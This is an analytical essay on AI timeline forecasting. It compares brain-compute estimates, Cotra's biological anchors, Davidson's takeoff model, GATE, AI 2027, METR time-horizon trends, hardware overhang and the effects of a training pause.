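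Bostrom's dates for supercomputers were right at both ends of his range, and Kurzweil's was three years early. LineShine runs at 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, about 2,000 times Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 for the brain. A single H100 chip reaches 10^15 at 16-bit precision. AI Impacts lists published estimates as high as 10^25, so one can still argue that no machine matches the brain. But if the middle estimates are right, fast enough hardware existed for more than a decade before anyone built a machine as capable as a person. The supercomputers were running physical simulations, and nobody had software that could have used their speed to think.

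The amount of computing that $1,000 buys is closer to Moravec's forecast than to Kurzweil's. At the H100's 2025 price, $1,000 buys 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, Moravec's figure of 10^14 should cost $1,000 by about 2028. Kurzweil's figure still cost more than 500 times that much in 2025, and at the same growth rate it would not fall to $1,000 until about 2041.

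Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec thought the brain needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. Ordinary memory chips cost $27.50 per gigabyte in October 2026, so the memory alone would cost $2.75 million.

### Cotra's biological anchors

All these forecasts cover only the computing needed to run a mind, which is much less than the amount needed to train one. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her work, also for Open Philanthropy, drew on Carlsmith's.

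Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the model. For most of the estimates, the calculation is:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × data points × horizon length

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. Horizon length is roughly the number of subjective seconds before one can tell whether a change to the model helped. It is short for predicting the next word and could be years for a skill whose results take years to appear. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty and let it range from one to 10^9 subjective seconds.

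She gave weights to six guesses about the training compute, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
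| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. For the lifetime anchor, 32 years at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 10^24 FLOP. Her median for this anchor is much higher, partly because engineers' designs usually start out less efficient than nature's, and partly because a low figure would imply that models at the time had a good chance of being transformative.

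These totals assume the methods of 2020. To find when developers could afford them, Cotra projected three trends:

| Trend | Assumption | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years, up to a million-fold | 32% |
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to 1% of GDP | 41% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years, up to a cap | 26% to 41% |

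Cotra's model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She took 2050 as her median.

Two years later, Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought short-horizon training might be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected.

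### The assumptions against the record to 2026

Cotra's assumption that hardware would improve by 32% a year was good. That rate is near the lower end of the measured rates, and even 49% a year would make only a twofold difference from 2020 to 2026. The million-fold cap is probably too generous. If the central estimate of the physical limit is right, computing on ordinary chips could become at most about 1,800 times cheaper than on an H100 at today's electricity prices. A lower cap would change only the dates after about 2050.

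In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges that Cotra's spending assumption was also close. His data run to about 2025, when she expected a rapid rise in spending to end, but it has not ended so far. In the autumn of 2026, the cost of the largest AI site and the computing bills of OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing by a factor of 2.3 to 4 a year. Those figures include much besides training, and developers do not publish what their largest runs cost. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, the cost of a single run would reach 1% of US GDP in about 2044 at Cotra's slower rate, but in about 2033 if it kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as it had since 2016.

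The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, the part on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because she expected researchers to find it harder to optimize for a broad ability than for one benchmark. Alexander reports that the actual gain was about threefold a year. He explains the difference by saying that progress is slower on easy, well-explored tasks such as AlexNet's than at the frontier.

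Together with more computing, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth, and her assumptions for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.5-fold. As a rough calculation, if algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 was worth about 8 × 10^28 FLOP in Cotra's units. That is above the lifetime anchor and a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor.

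| Anchor | Reached at 2.5-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2039 | Late 2030 |

Alexander cites a similar result from John Crox, who got 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth rates into a later version of the model that includes feedback from AI to research. Both calculations assume that spending can keep rising at its recent pace for several more years.

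### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued in 2021 that comparing computers with brains does not narrow down when advanced AI will arrive. Brains and computers use operations in different ways, so the number one needs is a poor guide to the number the other needs. The number a computer needs also depends on what its designers know, and a new method could change it by more than any trend in algorithms would predict. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to produce it, researchers would probably find better ones first.

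Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report does not make. Cotra claimed only that developers could build AI by brute force, not that they would. Epoch AI's explanation likewise treats the date as a "soft upper bound". On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky stresses two conclusions that need fewer assumptions. He writes that AI models will soon be comparable in size to the brain for the first time, and that the necessary computing will probably become affordable this century even if very high estimates of it are correct.

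This reply is a large concession, because an upper bound is compatible with almost any earlier date, and people also used the median from Cotra's model for planning. The bound also depends on developers knowing which designs to search and in what environment to test them, since repeating evolution's amount of computation would not help otherwise.

The dispute resumed in 2026. Alexander argues that the strange anchors did little harm, since the highest and lowest cancel out and the middle one alone gives nearly the same date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that if a method produces an absurd figure, such as one dominated by nematodes, it gives no reason to trust its other figures. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two, because five such errors usually combine to less than a factor of five, but they fail when the forecaster does not understand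 an input at all.

The post is right that cancelling proves nothing, because the middle anchor also depends on a guess about horizon length. But errors in the anchors matter less when progress is fast. Cotra's range of horizons spans nine orders of magnitude, which would take 23 years to cover at 2.5-fold growth a year and less than nine years at 10.7-fold.

The two sides also disagree about whether the new method Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* says it has, in models that reason at length before answering and so gain ability without a larger training run. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. Long reasoning did speed up progress, but developers still get it by training the same kind of network with more computing. Cotra's basic picture has therefore held up better than Yudkowsky expected, although his forecast of an earlier date has done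 better than hers.

### Which parts held up

The hardware trend was the most accurate part of these forecasts, except where Kurzweil assumed that it would keep accelerating. The brain estimates remain untested, though current models offer some indirect evidence. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A person reads three or four words a second, or about five tokens. At that speed, the model does roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP per second, less than a two-thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. Either useful mental work needs much less computing than the brain does, or the brain spends most of its computing on things that language models lack, such as movement and constant learning. In both cases, 10^15 FLOP/s is not a threshold at which machines become intelligent.

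The early forecasts were weakest in how they linked computing to ability, and Cotra improved that link by asking how much computing it takes to train a model. Moravec had partly anticipated this in 1998, when he predicted that large computers would train programs for many smaller robots to copy, but he still budgeted for a $1,000 computer. Developers did not wait for a $1,000 computer to match the brain, because a company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model and then sell the work of many copies.

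Chips turned out to matter less than the blogger nostalgebraist implied in complaining that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. On a logarithmic scale, they supply about 31% of the yearly growth in effective compute under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. They supply about 17% of the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander reports, even if computing per dollar rises 49% a year. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, making chips ten times cheaper overnight would bring a given training run forward by only about a year.

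## Forecasts that combine spending, chips and algorithms

Spending is growing and algorithms are improving along with chips, so forecasters combine all three to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The simplest method assumes that all three rates stay constant. Other models assume that AI will speed up research on chips and algorithms, so they predict faster progress but depend on more guesses.

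### Adding up the growth rates

The basic formula for the wait is:

years to target = *N* ÷ (*h* + *s* + *a*)

*N* is the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute still has to grow. The yearly growth rates, also in orders of magnitude, are *h* for price-performance, *s* for spending on the largest training run and *a* for algorithmic efficiency. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest run as software quality times FLOP per dollar times dollars spent, so the three growth rates add.

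Taking the base-10 logarithm of a yearly growth factor converts it to orders of magnitude. These illustrative rates are close to recent estimates:

| Input | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 0.17 | 49% | Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate for 2023 to 2025 |
| Spending | 0.34 | 2.2-fold | Between the growth in hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers (1.9-fold) and in frontier training cost (2.4-fold) |
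| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.48 | 3-fold | Recent estimates for language models |

Suppose a certain ability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest run, so that *N* is 3. The wait is then about three years, and removing one input at a time shows how much each contributes:

| What keeps growing | Orders of magnitude per year | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.99 | 3.0 |
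| Spending and algorithms | 0.82 | 3.7 |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| Price-performance and spending | 0.51 | 5.9 |

Freezing chip technology would delay this target by seven or eight months. Estimates of how fast chips improve differ, but using 30% a year instead of 49% adds only about two months.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain of the three. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Older studies found that the computing needed for a fixed result halves every 9 to 16 months, which means efficiency grows 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. At 1.7-fold a year, the wait in the example would be four years.

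The illustrative rates for chips and spending together imply that training runs grow 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reports faster growth in training compute, four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth at that rate can continue for a while even if the world's stock of chips grows more slowly, because in 2025 a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the installed capacity while it was running. A developer could have done a run 40 times as large if it had been able to get all the existing chips.

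### Why nobody knows the target

The formula gives a date only if *N* is known. In its projections for 2030, Epoch AI says it is unclear how much more scaling would produce AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person, or whether this would also take a major algorithmic advance. Some tasks had shown little improvement as models grew, so there was no trend to extend. Cotra's anchors for the training requirement range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. At the illustrative rates, each extra order of magnitude adds a year, so a modest error in *N* shifts the date more than a complete halt in chip progress.

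When experts are asked directly for a date, their answers also depend on how the question is worded. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for fully automating every occupation.

The idea of a single target is also a considerable simplification, because it assumes that a better algorithm only reduces the computing a model needs. Some new methods may instead make possible tasks that the old ones could not do with any affordable amount of computing. In that case the date depends on when somebody finds the method, which cannot be predicted by adding up growth rates.

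### Davidson's feedback loop

The formula also assumes that AI does not affect its own rate of progress. Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy drops this assumption. He measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. His best guess is that a developer using 2020 algorithms would need 10^36 FLOP to train a model that could do all of these tasks and 10^32 FLOP for one that could do a fifth of them. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. With human effort alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap would take eight years.

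AI shortens the time needed to develop advanced AI by doing some of the research. A larger training run produces a model that can do more tasks, including some in chip design and algorithm research. Chips and algorithms then improve faster, and AI also makes the economy grow, which leaves more money for training. All of this makes the next training run larger.

Davidson calculates that if AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in a field, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. The lower figure comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, and the upper figure applies when there are so many AI workers that only the human tasks limit output. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by between two and eight.

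Hardware research is also part of the feedback loop. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings in FLOP per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings for algorithms. Hardware research looks very productive on this measure, but cumulative spending responds slowly to changes in yearly spending. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Hardware research also needs laboratories and machines. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would speed it up by about 100 times.

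The median results from 10,000 simulations show when the loop starts to matter:

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

For most of the period, chips improve at roughly their historical rate. The doubling every four months in the last row is hard to believe for hardware, because a new chip factory takes around two years to build. Almost all of the improvement would have to come from new designs made in existing factories.

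In the median simulation, AI could automate all cognitive tasks in 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives with the same training requirements. Going from a fifth of tasks to all of them takes about three years. With much lower training requirements, centered on 10^31 FLOP, the median date moves to late 2033.

Davidson also varied each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The training requirement and the size of the gap had the most effect on the speed of that last step. The returns to software research ranked fourth, and the returns to hardware research were not among the seven inputs he lists. This ranking covers only the speed of the transition, and hardware could matter more for when it begins. Raising the training requirement a million-fold, from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP, delays full automation by only 12 years in his model and 19 in Cotra's. In Davidson's model, a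 higher requirement leaves more time for partly capable AI to speed up research, which shortens the delay.

Davidson cautiously assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, far slower than tripling every year. According to the AI Futures Project, updating his model with the faster growth of computing and algorithms since 2023 moves its median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

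### GATE and the cost of building quickly

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the world economy with an imaginary planner who decides each year how much to spend on chips, research and everything else. The planner tries to maximize people's consumption over time. As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, the economy produces more, and the planner reinvests part of the gain in AI.

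GATE treats hardware in more detail than Davidson does. The technical paper of the same name uses this equation for the yearly growth of *H*, the computing that a dollar of hardware provides:

growth of *H* = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *R*^*λ* × (log *H*max − log *H*) ÷ (log *H*max − log *H*₀)

*R* is spending on hardware research, *θ* sets the overall pace, and *λ* is how strongly progress responds to spending. A positive *φ* means each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The last factor starts at 1 and falls to zero as chips approach a physical limit, *H*max. If the limit were 1,800 times today's level, this factor would halve the growth rate once chips were about 42 times better.

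A better algorithm can run on every chip already installed, but better chips help only those who buy them. Suppose the world's stock of computing grows 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires any chips. If algorithms became twice as efficient, effective compute would double at once. If new chips instead began to provide twice as much computing per dollar, the stock after one year would be four times today's level rather than 2.5 times, a gain of 60%. After two years the gain would be 84%. Fast growth therefore spreads hardware improvements quickly, but their effect still comes later than that of software improvements.

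In GATE, the cost of adding chips also rises faster than the square of the rate at which the planner adds them, to reflect shortages of factories and equipment. The existing stock loses about 30% of its value each year to wear and obsolescence, so the planner must keep buying chips to maintain it.

Despite these brakes, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world economy, followed by economic growth of 23% in 2027. They call the growth figure extremely unlikely. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, and the total including buildings and research was still far below $25 trillion. Adding uncertainty for investors and letting developers keep only part of the benefits of their research cut the first year's investment in the model from 24% of world output to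 15%, which is still far too high.

According to the AI Futures Project, AI could do all tasks in 2034 under GATE's median settings. Epoch AI's documentation describes such dates as conditional on the assumptions a user enters, and Epoch AI does not offer them as its own predictions. More generally, the world in GATE could automate most tasks within two decades even if research on both hardware and algorithms gave only modest returns. This suggests that the result is not very sensitive to hardware progress, partly because the planner is willing to buy so many chips. If real investors stay more cautious than the planner, cheaper chips would matter more than they do in GATE.

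### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. Its hardware forecast, the *Compute Forecast*, is separate from its forecast of what AI does. The *Compute Forecast* uses bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to project that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

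This projection has held up well so far. Its path gives about 19 million for the end of 2025, compared with 20.2 million in Epoch AI's sales estimates. For the end of September 2026, it gives about 35 million, slightly below the 40 million that recent sales growth implies.

In the scenario's main feedback loop, which doesn't involve chips, AI first becomes a superhuman coder, able to do all the programming at an AI company faster and better than its staff, and then speeds up research on algorithms. In the model of what follows, the amount of computing stays fixed, and each doubling in the speed of research takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together would take another 2.3 years, because 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … adds up to 3.3. In practice, AI would reach some limit before then.

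With its middle settings, the older model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Project's replacement, released in December 2025, moved that to December 2031. The five-year difference breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing and staff | 1 year |
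| Experiments need computing as well as researchers | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs | 1 year |

Computing therefore accounts for between one and two years of the change. The new model starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, and extends the trend in them based on how fast effective compute grows. It includes the computing used both to train AI models and to run experiments. In most simulations, however, more than half of the progress comes from software.

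Computing power may become more important after AI has taken over research. In the new model's middle case, AI that improved only its own judgment about which experiments to run would improve more and more slowly, with each doubling taking 20% longer than the last. Further progress would then need more chips. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last, and AI can improve quickly on the hardware it already has. The AI Futures Project says this part of the model rests on very little evidence.

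The model leaves out the feedback loop in which AI improves chip design, runs chip factories and expands the economy. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts for this by hand. With his settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, largely because of the missing loop. He raised the chance of a transition in less than a year only from 26% to 30%, because chips take a long time to design and make.

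The AI Futures Project's dates have moved back and forth. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group later moved its dates slightly earlier again. These changes within a single year are larger than the delay from freezing chip technology in the example with three fixed rates.

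METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether this detail matters. The simplified model gives a similar date, around 2032. The date moves back most when software improvements become harder to find more quickly, or when the share of automated tasks rises more slowly with effective compute. The other inputs have modest effects. METR names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts.

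### If computing grows more slowly

Most of these forecasts assume that computing keeps growing quickly. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the one for *AI 2027*, projects that growth in the world's AI computing will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet machines for chip factories.

Whitfill and colleagues examine what such a slowdown would do. They measure AI by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing used for AI research and training also grew exponentially. Their model consists of two relations:

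*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. In the second relation, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing for experiments, *E*, and a higher *β* makes new ideas harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency grows at *λ*/*β* times the rate of experimental computing. Since the time horizon and computing have both grown at steady rates, growth in one is proportional to growth in the other. Halving the growth rate of computing would therefore halve that of the time horizon.

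The simple formula in the earlier example treats algorithmic progress as independent of chips and spending. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on computing power for experiments, freezing chip technology also slows algorithms, and the total rate falls from 0.99 to 0.66 orders of magnitude a year. A 1,000-fold gain would then take 4.5 years, compared with 3.7 under the simple formula. If spending were frozen instead, it would take nine years, compared with 4.6.

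To check part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mainly from training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines with similar slopes. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training data, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the families. Training with ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, most of these time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the comparison covered only two families.

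They then used OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. The slowdown in this forecast comes from spending alone. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 under the old trend. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

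Returns to computing showed signs of diminishing at the top of the range. Allowing for this lengthens the delays, for example from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, as halving the growth of computing would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

The weak point of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is its assumption that computing, not labor, limits research, which rules out the software feedback loop at the center of *AI 2027*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon trend, expects a milder slowdown because companies short of computing would invest more in algorithms. It also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is plausible if that automation does not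 happen.

The projected slowdown had not begun at the leading developers by late 2026. Their spending on computing was still growing three- or fourfold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its data center capacity to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. This growth is not yet evidence against the projection, which has the slowdown starting later.

### Hardware overhang

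Hardware can also affect what happens after somebody builds a powerful AI system. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if software were the last thing missing for human-level AI. Chips would keep getting cheaper while researchers searched for the right program, so there would already be enough hardware to run it very fast or in a great many copies when they found it. Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the name hardware overhang. If hardware were the last thing missing instead, the first system would need one of the world's largest machines, and copies would spread only as chips became cheaper.

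Modern AI produces a kind of overhang even when hardware is scarce, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. In an extreme example based on Davidson's assumptions, training a fully capable AI takes 10^36 FLOP, which requires 10^29 FLOP/s if spread over 10^7 seconds, or about four months. If each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s to run, the machines that trained the model could then run ten trillion copies. These figures assume 2020 algorithms, so they are not a count of real chips, but the ratio is why running the finished model is rarely the bottleneck in his simulations.

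A present-day example gives smaller numbers:

copies = (chips × peak speed × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

A million H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, together do about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 20% utilization. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chips can produce about a billion tokens a second. That is enough to run 20 million copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, which is ten times as fast as a person reads.

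One data center can supply this much computing. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by the start of 2028.

Memory limits reduce the number of copies, sometimes by a lot. The calculation puts 20 copies on each chip. At 50 tokens a second, an H100 has 20 milliseconds per token, enough time to read 67 of its 80 gigabytes of memory. If the model has a trillion parameters in total, stored at 8 bits each and spread over 64 linked chips, reading them takes up 16 of the 67 gigabytes on each chip. The remaining 51 gigabytes give each copy about 2.6 gigabytes, enough for a conversation of roughly 3,000 tokens under the assumptions Epoch AI used for gaming cards.

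Under the same assumptions, an agent working through 100,000 tokens would need about 88 gigabytes of working memory, and the million chips could run only about 600,000 copies. If a newer model needs a tenth as much memory for each conversation, the chips could run about six million. Estimates of the number of copies should therefore include the memory assumed for each one.

Twenty million copies would also share the same weaknesses, so they are not equivalent to 20 million new employees with different skills. Many kinds of work also depend on experiments, equipment or other people's decisions. Davidson expects that limited computing for experiments could hold back even AI research, where extra copies should be most useful.

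### Whether a pause would make the later jump larger

The overhang comes up in debates about slowing AI down. Some people worry that if governments or companies stopped training larger models while chips kept improving, AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Kokotajlo similarly suspects that if advanced AI takes longer than expected for any reason, the transition could be extremely fast because so much computing power will have accumulated by then.

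The three illustrative growth rates show how large the leap might be if developers did not enlarge their training runs for three years and then immediately used everything that had accumulated. The target is again a 1,000-fold gain.

| What continues during the pause | Jump when the pause ends | Target reached after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 6.0 years |
| Chip improvement | 3-fold | 5.5 years |
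| Chip improvement and spending growth | 34-fold | 4.5 years |
| Chip improvement, spending growth and algorithm research | 930-fold | 3.0 years |

Better chips alone produce a small overhang. The large jumps require companies to keep expanding their data centers for models they are not allowed to train. They might expand somewhat, because customers would still want to use existing models and chips bought for inference can often be used for training later. But much of the spending on new data centers depends on companies expecting better models, and a long pause would probably weaken that expectation. Unused capacity also loses value. If a company stopped buying chips and its existing chips lost 30% of their value each year, only about a third of that value would be left after three years.

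The last row of the table supports the people who worry. If a rule limited only the size of training runs, while researchers kept improving algorithms and companies kept buying chips, it would not delay this target. It would replace three years of gradual progress with one leap, giving everyone else less chance to notice problems in weaker systems first. Whitfill and colleagues' model makes this outcome less likely, because researchers learn partly by running large experiments, and a cap on training would presumably limit some of those too.

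Supporters of a pause can point to the other rows, which show the target arriving one and a half to three years later, even though the jump is larger than without a pause. People could use that time to improve safety methods or write rules. Whether the delay is worth the larger jump depends on how much anyone can learn about dangerous systems before those systems exist. If safety research needs the newest models to work on, the extra time is less useful than its length suggests.

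In Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, later arrival of AI tends to go with a slower transition, mainly because AI that is hard to build both arrives late and tends to improve slowly. A deliberate pause would delay AI without making it harder to build, so this result does not settle whether a pause would slow the transition. A pause would also leave room for a developer to rapidly increase its share of the world's chips when the pause ended. In Davidson's simulations, most transitions shorter than a year involve a rapid increase in the share of chips used by one training run.

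The size of the overhang therefore depends more on the policy than on the trend in chips. A limit on training runs alone could leave a large overhang, while a limit that also covered new data centers would leave mainly the improvement in chip price-performance, about threefold in three years. At the illustrative rates, chips, spending and algorithms together normally produce a threefold gain in about six months, so if chips were the only source of overhang, the end of such a pause would bring something closer to half a year of normal progress than to a sudden leap.
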